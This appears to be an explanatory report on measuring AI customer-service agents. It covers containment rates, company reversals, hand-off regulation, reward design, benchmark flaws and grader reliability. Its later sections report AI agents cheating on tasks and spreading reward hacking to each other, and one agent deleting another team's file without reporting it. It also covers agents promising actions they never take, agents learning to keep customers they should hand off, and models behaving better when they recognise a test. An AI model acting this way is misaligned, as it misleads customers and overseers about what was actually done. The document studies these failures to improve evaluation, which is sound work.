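An AI service agent can contain 70% of its conversations because it solves most problems, because customers give up, or because they can't find a way to reach a person. All three may be true at the same company. The containment rate alone doesn't show how many conversations ended for each reason, and the Canada Revenue Agency's count of deflected calls had the same limitation.

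| Data | Problems solved | Customers gave up | Hand-off hard to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat contact by chat, phone and email | Low | High, unless customers leave the company | High, often by another channel |
| Requests for a person | Few | Few | Many, with few successful |
| End of the conversation | A full answer, sometimes thanks | A wrong or irrelevant answer | Repeated requests or menus |
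| Account records | Refund or change went through | No change | No change |
| Callback to a random sample | Customer confirms the fix | Customer still has the problem | Customer tried to reach a person |

Repeat contact rates, requests for a person, and account records each give an incomplete picture of whether an AI agent solved the customer's problem. Low repeat contact can mean that customers switched to a competitor, so the company should also check how many cancel in the following months. Counts of requests for a person can be too low because customers who can't find the button may never type a request. Account records can confirm that a refund was issued, but not that the agent correctly explained how a contract works.

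A more direct test would be to give a random half of customers a clearly labeled button for a human agent, in every chat and from the first message. If containment barely falls, difficulty reaching a person wasn't what kept customers with the AI. If it falls from 70% to 55% and repeat contact falls too, the company had been keeping customers with an AI that couldn't help them. If containment falls but repeat contact stays the same, many customers may simply prefer a person, and the company has to decide whether meeting that preference is worth the extra wages.

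Salesforce's own figures show why more than one measure is necessary. The company reports that its AI has handled 4.3 million inquiries on its help site and resolved 70% of them. Stauber, who works on the system, says the goals are to raise the resolution rate and reduce the total number of support cases. The number of cases is a useful check on the resolution rate, because customers with unsolved problems will often open a case. But both measures also improve if customers give up or can't reach anyone. Salesforce also aims to give customers an easy way to reach a person, and data on how often they used it would be more informative than either figure.

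Salesforce (2026) agreed in June to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion and expected the deal to close around the end of the year. Salesforce would then have two products that use different versions of these definitions. One would count a silent customer as satisfied after two hours, and the other after a day.

### Two companies that changed course

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this and took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones to keep up.

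The bank reversed the decision in August but did not abandon AI. It apologized to the workers, acknowledged that it hadn't considered all the relevant factors, and said the jobs were not redundant.

Even the bank's figure only weakly supported the cuts. At 12 minutes each, 2,000 calls take 400 hours, or about 11 full-time jobs. To fill 45 jobs, the average call would have to take around 50 minutes. Some of the 45 may have done other work, but the gap is large enough that someone should have questioned it. The figure also counted calls that didn't reach a person, which doesn't establish that those callers got what they needed. If some of them didn't, one would expect other calls to rise.

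The Swedish payments company Klarna made a more limited reversal. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant, after one month in use, had handled two thirds of customer service chats, was doing the work of 700 full-time human agents and had cut repeat inquiries by 25%. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person, but it kept the assistant and continued to praise its results.

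Klarna had reported that repeat contact, a better measure than containment, had improved. Quality may have fallen later, as the AI took on harder problems, or in ways that didn't lead customers to contact Klarna again. On Taobao, customers served only by the AI rated it much lower but returned no more often. Klarna published too little data to tell which explanation is right. Neither case is evidence that deployments usually fail, since reversals attract more news coverage than quiet successes.

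### Access to a person

In a Gartner survey of 5,728 customers in December 2023, 64% said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. Their most common concern was that it would become harder to reach a person. Gartner sells advice to customer service managers, so it has an interest in the subject, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate opposition to AI. The survey is three years old, and it measured people's expectations rather than their experience with a particular system. Some customers who dislike the idea of a chatbot may still be glad to use one to get a refund late at night.

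Some lawmakers have given consumers a right to reach a person. EU Directive 2023/2673, on financial services sold at a distance, required member states to apply its rules from June 19, 2026. If a company uses online tools such as chatbots, a consumer may ask for and obtain human intervention before signing a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The right covers a customer choosing a loan online, but not a phone company's customer with a billing dispute.

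On October 20, 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection published a much broader proposed rule for automated customer service, which the mayor's administration calls the first of its kind in the country. Businesses would have to disclose that they use an automated system and let customers talk to a person instead, according to *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026). The system would also have to help in a "reasonable and timely manner". It could not keep sending people to menus that don't answer their question, or respond with irrelevant or incorrect information.

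New York City's proposed rule would apply to phone menus as well as chatbots. A business would commit a deceptive trade practice if it didn't tell customers clearly at the start that they aren't dealing with a person (Ashurst Perkins Coie, *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*). If the chatbot can't do what a customer asks, the business would have to connect the customer to a human agent quickly (Gold, 2026, *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*).

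The department's commissioner, Samuel Levine, argued that companies had used technology to ignore complaints and obstruct refunds, and that AI would make this worse. According to *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026), an announcement by the advocacy group Protect Borrowers, the city relied partly on research by the group itself and a center at Columbia Law School. The city's release, published by Newsroom America as *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026), set a December deadline for public comments, so the proposal was not yet in force in early December.

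If the city adopts the rule, it would mainly reduce the third kind of containment, in which customers can't find a way out. It would help less with the abandoned chat in the billing example, because that customer never asked for a person. The AI had given her a clear answer and she believed it. The ban on incorrect information might cover her case, but an inspector would need her later bill to prove the answer was wrong.

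A company could also offer to connect a customer to a person and then leave the customer in a queue for an hour. To check for this, an inspector would need to know how long each customer who asks for a person waits before a human agent answers or the customer gives up. The Social Security Administration's callbacks show how much the measured wait depends on when timing starts and stops.

The rule could also provide some of the missing evidence. A company that serves customers in New York City and elsewhere could change its hand-offs only in the city at first. If containment then fell there but not elsewhere, and fewer New Yorkers came back with the same problem, the company would have good reason to change its hand-offs everywhere.

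## AI service agents in training and testing

Before customers use an AI service agent, its developers train it to raise one score and test it on another. In one common training method, reinforcement learning, they give the model a logged conversation up to the customer's last message and have it write several replies. A scoring rule, called the reward, rates each reply, and training makes the model more likely to write replies like those that scored above the group's average. Over thousands of conversations, the model increasingly writes the kinds of replies the rule scores highly, whether or not they help customers.

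Developers can't wait weeks to learn whether each reply solved the problem, so they reward a stand-in, or proxy. The table uses the example of the customer whose phone company charged her twice, and a reply assuring her that the second charge will drop off by itself.

| What developers reward | How the false reassurance scores |
|---|---|
| Similarity to human replies | High, if human agents often say the same |
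| An automated grader's score | High, unless the grader can see that the charge is a real payment |
| The customer's rating | High, because she leaves relieved |
| A completed task | Low, if the rule looks for a refund in her account |

### Rewarding one claim at a time

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these proxies on an AI service agent for a bank's referral program, which pays customers a bonus for inviting friends. The agent can look up rules and customer records. It then answers, asks a question, transfers the customer to a person, or sends them back to general routing. It can't change anything in an account.

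An AI that copied past replies by the bank's human agents would learn to state things it couldn't check. The documents and records available to the AI fully supported only about 75% of the 8,680 factual claims in those replies. The human agents were seldom wrong, but they could see records that the AI couldn't.

The researchers therefore scored individual claims. Accuracy measures how well the evidence the AI looked up supports its claims. Coverage measures how much of the human agent's reply also appears in the AI's reply, counting either every claim or only the verified ones. They tried each reward on 500 real chats that the bank's old bot had failed to handle. One automated grader flagged replies that contained an unsupported claim, distorted the evidence or broke a rule. Another judged whether the reply addressed the customer's need, without checking the facts.

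| Reward | Answers flagged | Need addressed | Chats answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| Coverage only, all claims | 82.4% | 89.4% | 81.6% |
| Coverage only, verified claims | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| Accuracy and coverage of all claims | 39.1% | 72.6% | 81.2% |
| Accuracy and coverage of verified claims (balanced) | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |
| Balanced, plus a bonus for looking things up | 26.7% | 60.2% | 70.0% |
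| Balanced, plus the bonus and a rule penalty | 17.2% | 59.1% | 79.8% |
| As above, with human style and customer need replacing coverage | 23.5% | 72.4% | 78.2% |
| Accuracy-first, plus the bonus and a rule penalty | 12.3% | 60.5% | 78.2% |
| Accuracy-first, plus the bonus and penalties for specific errors | 8.1% | 70.5% | 89.3% |
| Final version, which also penalizes long or malformed output | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

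Rewarding only accuracy made the agent evasive, because a short reply that leaves half the question unanswered contains little that could be wrong. Rewarding only coverage made it fill its answers with claims it couldn't support.

The balanced reward combines accuracy p and coverage c as 2pc ÷ (p + c). It gives the same score, 0.67, to a fully supported reply that covers half of the human agent's points and to a reply that covers every point but has support for only half its claims. The accuracy-first reward starts from p × (0.3 + 0.7c), which gives the first reply 0.65 and the second 0.5. That change alone cut flagged answers from 17.2% to 12.3%.

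The model also nearly stopped consulting the bank's documents under the balanced reward, since it could answer from memorized patterns. A small bonus for finding the right documents helped. Doubling it made things worse, and 30.7% of answers were flagged, perhaps because the model could then reach the maximum score with a weaker answer.

The largest gain in addressing customers' needs without losing accuracy came from human review. Assessors read 674 answers, and the researchers turned the recurring errors into ten specific checks. This process is slow and has to be repeated when the model makes a new kind of error.

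The final agent still made some errors. It brought in outside facts in 0.8% of answers, compared with 6.0% for a version trained to imitate OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But it distorted the evidence it had found in 8.0% of answers, only slightly less often than the imitating version, at 10.2%. Stoianov and colleagues give a constructed example in which the rules provide for a status update within 96 hours, but the agent tells the customer that her bonus will arrive in that time. This error is similar to the false reassurance in the billing example, and it is harder to spot than an invented claim because it is based on a real document.

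The reward also discouraged hand-offs. During training, the agent received no reward for handing a customer to a person unless the customer had asked for one in recognizable words or the case seemed to need no lookups. The final agent answered 89% of the test chats, compared with 72% for GPT-5.5, but it addressed the customer's need in only 71.5% of chats, compared with 86% for GPT-5.5. The agent may have learned to keep some customers it should have handed off.

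### What happened with real customers

The bank then randomly assigned 19,118 customers to five systems for nine days. "Closed without a person" is the same measure as containment.

| System | Closed without a person | Human agents' time per customer | Critical errors in reviewed chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule-based bot | 63.3% | Baseline | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% | −29% | Not reported |
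| Imitator of GPT-5.5 | 82.2% | −27% | 3.1% |
| Agent rewarded for human style | 78.6% | −11% | 2.8% |
| Final agent | 84.4% | −29% | 0.9% |

In an offline comparison, a grader judged answers by how closely they followed templates of good human replies, and it preferred the human-style agent's answers to the final agent's 74% of the time. But in live use, the human-style agent closed fewer chats than the final agent and saved human agents less than half as much time.

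A larger, eight-day test compared the final agent with the old bot on about 17,500 conversations each. The final agent closed 80.8% of its conversations without a human agent, compared with 63.3% for the old bot. Stoianov and colleagues also counted repeat contacts, because they don't treat a closed chat as a solved problem.

| Customers who came back within | Old bot | Final agent |
|---|---|---|
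| 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% |
| 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |

This is good evidence that the agent wasn't simply getting rid of customers. Requests for a human agent stayed at just under 12%, and customer ratings dipped slightly, though the dip could be due to chance. But the advantage shrank with time. Judging from the figures, 10.9% of the new agent's customers first came back between the second and fifth days, compared with 8.6% of the old bot's. Some answers may have worked for two days and then failed, and a center that stopped counting at 48 hours would have missed those failures.

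The comparison was also with an old bot, not with human agents. The new system had better documents and one extra tool as well as new training. Because the new system only gives information, it had no opportunity to say it had issued a refund when it hadn't.

### Passing a test by doing nothing

Agents that change accounts mostly face simulated customers. The best-known test is tau-bench, which the AI company Sierra released in 2024. A language model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop, and the agent has a written policy and tools for changing orders and bookings. The test then compares the final database with the correct one, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes.

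Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the policy doesn't allow anyone to change, so the correct final database is the same as the starting one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that submitting empty replies to every airline task passed 38% of them, while an agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, passed 35%.

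In the results of *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), at least seven of 14 model setups, including GPT-5 at 30%, scored below the 38% that empty replies would earn on the airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, but that score doesn't show how many of the tasks that an empty reply fails it solved. It solved 26% of them if it also passed every task that an empty reply passes, and 87% if it passed none of those.

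Other faults in the test made agents look worse than they were. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that removing flawed airline tasks raised the average share of tasks that models solved on all five tries from 20.8% to 40.0%.

A later version, tau2-bench, adds a telecom setting in which the customer also has to act, for example on their own phone. Its tasks list the actions an ideal agent would take, and the test can check for these actions as well as the final state of the database. The action check should catch an empty reply wherever the list includes a lookup. But *MM-tau-p²* (Purwar and Choudhary, 2026) found that it also fails good agents. It rejected a sum entered as "2+1" because the list had "1+2". It also marked an agent down for not looking up a product that the simulated customer, who began with two, had dropped early.

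Inaction may still raise scores on the newer airline tasks. *No Action Without a NOD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that lets an agent hold back when it is unsure. In the shop setting, all six models completed fewer tasks with this method, and one fell from 38% to 14%. In the airline setting, five of the six completed more. This may be because caution suits strict airline rules, but a test in which doing nothing is often correct would give the same result.

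### Promises, hand-offs and early endings

None of these tests sets out to measure the three behaviors of human agents, but each has a rough counterpart.

Premature closure is the easiest to find. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reexamined chats that three models had passed on tau-bench. Depending on the model and setting, 27% to 78% of the passes contained a violation, such as a misstated policy or an invented price. On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 scored 68% and Kimi-K2-Thinking 61% by the ordinary measure. When only passes without violations counted, their scores fell to 16% and 27%.

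Most of these violations look like mistakes rather than gaming. GPT-5 came closest to a false "solved" when it repeatedly told customers it would do something, got their confirmation, and never did it. The percentages work out to about seven such violations in roughly 120 passed airline chats. The test setup may have caused some of them, because the simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the chat in the same message, leaving the agent no chance to act.

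Needless hand-offs can appear when developers try to reduce errors. Stoianov and colleagues removed flawed answers from the examples their agent learned to imitate. The share of flagged answers fell from 19.5% to 13.6%, but the agent answered 60% of chats instead of 70% and sent 23% of customers back to general routing, up from 15%. It addressed customers' needs slightly more often, so many of those hand-offs were probably right.

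Purwar and Choudhary, who work for the customer service software company Sprinklr, addressed the same problem by instructing the agent to try further reasonable steps before escalating. This instruction is sensible if the agent gives up too soon, but a company could also use it to raise containment. Purwar and Choudhary's agents also asked customers many questions whose answers the agents already had, and a hand-off rate doesn't measure that extra effort for customers.

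Simulations rarely show agents hanging up on customers, because the simulated customer usually decides when the chat ends. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), the model playing the customer is told to treat any clear promise as a company commitment and to leave once the agent has met its expectations. An agent could fully satisfy this customer by promising a refund and never issuing it, because the simulated customer doesn't get a bill the next month or call back. A better simulation would have the customer return a week later, knowing the state of the account, and count that return against the agent.

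### Graders that read every conversation

An automated grader can score all of a center's chats, while a human team might review five per agent. Stoianov and colleagues compared their error grader with human reviewers on 1,025 answers. The grader caught 74% of the answers that at least one reviewer had flagged, and 83% of its flags matched a reviewer's. Agreement between the grader and the reviewers was 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

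The researchers then read all 291 disagreements.

| Cause of the disagreement | Answers |
|---|---|
| The grader missed a real error | 103 |
| The reviewers' software had garbled a currency symbol | 70 |
| The grader flagged an unsupported but harmless addition | 67 |
| The reviewers missed a required piece of information | 40 |
| Other | 11 |

Correcting for the garbled symbols and the missing information raised agreement to 0.62. So the human reviewers were also unreliable, and like the Canada Revenue Agency's reviewers, they overlooked omissions. But the grader still missed about one in six real errors.

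The measured error rate also depends on which model does the grading. GPT-5.5 flagged 8.6% of the final agent's answers, while Kimi K3 flagged 1.5% of the same answers. All four graders the researchers tried preferred the final agent to the imitator, so a grader can be good enough to compare two agents but useless for stating an error rate. A vendor that advertises an error rate should name its grader, and a buyer should run the same grader on its current system.

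A grader may also make the same mistakes as the agent. In this study, GPT-5.5 produced the examples for the imitator, scored the final agent's replies in training and then graded both systems. If it misreads a rule, an agent can learn the same mistake and still get full marks. The live review is better evidence. Human assessors, who didn't know which system had written each chat, found critical errors in 0.9% of the final agent's chats and 3.1% of the imitator's.

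Yang and colleagues' results fit this concern. In their system, a reviewer model checks any action that would change a customer's records before the agent takes it. Averaged over six models in the shop tasks, 79% of such actions were correct without this system, 82% with the same model as agent and reviewer, and 88% with the stronger GPT-5.1 as reviewer. Because GPT-5.1 is also more capable, the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from using a different model as reviewer.

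Grading every conversation doesn't help if the grader measures the wrong thing. The grader that judged whether a reply addressed the customer's need didn't check facts, which its designers had left to the other grader. It gave its highest score, 89.4%, to the agent with the most flagged answers. A center that used only this grader on every conversation would have picked the worst agent in the table with high statistical confidence.

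The grader for facts can also miss errors, because it compares answers with the company's documents. If the phone company's help page wrongly says that double charges always drop off within five days, the grader will approve that answer every time.

Checking the customer's account avoids grading a chat on how well it reads. If the second payment is still there and nobody has refunded it, the chat failed. But the grader has to know what the account should look like. Test designers decide this in advance, though *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (Chen, Liu and Yu, 2026) notes that small ambiguities in the rules or the expected database can still change the verdict. In live service, someone has to work out whether the customer was owed a refund. An account check also misses what the agent said. An agent that makes the refund but misstates the fee will pass, and if the customer only wanted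 an explanation, there is no account change to check.

A center can therefore check the account to see what the agent did, use a grader to assess what it said, and have people review a random sample of the chats that passed both checks. Cao and colleagues confirmed by hand about 95% of the violations that their grader had flagged in 131 airline chats, but reviewing flagged chats can't show how many bad ones the grader missed.

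Test designers can also build in shortcuts that leave a trace when an agent takes them. Efroni (2026), who considers both human inspection and model graders unreliable for detecting cheating, does this for computing tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. A contact center could do the same with a test account that contains a real double payment and an easy button for marking the case solved. Testers could then tell whether the agent pressed the button without correcting the payment, without having to interpret the transcript.

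### How often AI agents cheat

Outside customer service, researchers have measured cheating directly. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the other end, Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

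In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The closest contact center equivalent is probably an agent that clears its queue by closing other people's cases.

Other testers report cheating rates as minimums. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an automated monitor to look for banned shortcuts in its cybersecurity tests, and warned that the monitor may miss some. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models it tested cheated and, when asked afterwards, described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its review tool found, but the tool may also have missed some. An AI service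 agent's claim that it solved a case deserves no more trust than a human agent's.

Whether an AI agent cheats can depend as much on its setting as on the model. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by breaking a stated rule. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, but the effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

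Rejecting cheats didn't stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the shared record cheated as well, even though the cheat was nearly always marked as rejected. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In networks of 256 agents, 12% cheated after three rounds with warnings and 30% without. It also helped to bring in a new agent with only the previous agent's notes. The new agent was hardly more likely to cheat on the next problem than one whose predecessor had seen no cheat.

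Vaid found that telling lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests raised the number that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68, although no one told them to cheat. A company that writes "a chat counts as resolved if the customer doesn't reply" into its AI's instructions may similarly encourage the AI to game that measure.

These tasks are very different from helping a customer with a billing problem. They involve code, files and computer networks, and the agent can often see or alter whatever grades it. An AI service agent normally can't alter next week's repeat-contact figures. But it may be able to set its own resolution code, and when a customer has a problem it can't honestly solve, it is in much the same position as Vaid's agents with their faulty test. AI service agents usually start each chat afresh, so bad habits should spread less easily, unless the agents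 learn from a shared store of old cases marked "resolved".

The range from 0.8% to 62.8% is a reason for a company to test the particular model it plans to use, but it doesn't estimate how many customers that model would mislead. Gray Swan's tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and dark patterns (manipulative design) are closer to the risks of service work. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% and 30.7% on them, respectively. Neither test shows what happens when developers train a model on customers' ratings or give it a containment target. An experiment that did would be far more useful to a contact center than another coding test.

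### When a model recognizes a test

Language models can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, and some behave better when they recognize a test. A good test score may therefore reflect an agent's best behavior rather than its usual behavior. Human agents at the Canada Revenue Agency had the same advantage when they recognized a colleague's voice on a test call.

Simulated customers are probably easy to recognize, since they tend to arrive with one tidy problem and follow a script. Stoianov and colleagues instead replayed real conversations with the records as they stood at the time. This gives the model fewer clues that the conversation isn't live, but the recorded customer can't respond to what the new agent says.

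To check whether an AI agent behaves differently with customers than in tests, a company can compare how often the agent makes the same error in tests and in a random sample of live chats. The company has to use the same reviewers and the same kinds of problem for both, or it could mistake a harder mix of customers for a change in the agent's behavior.
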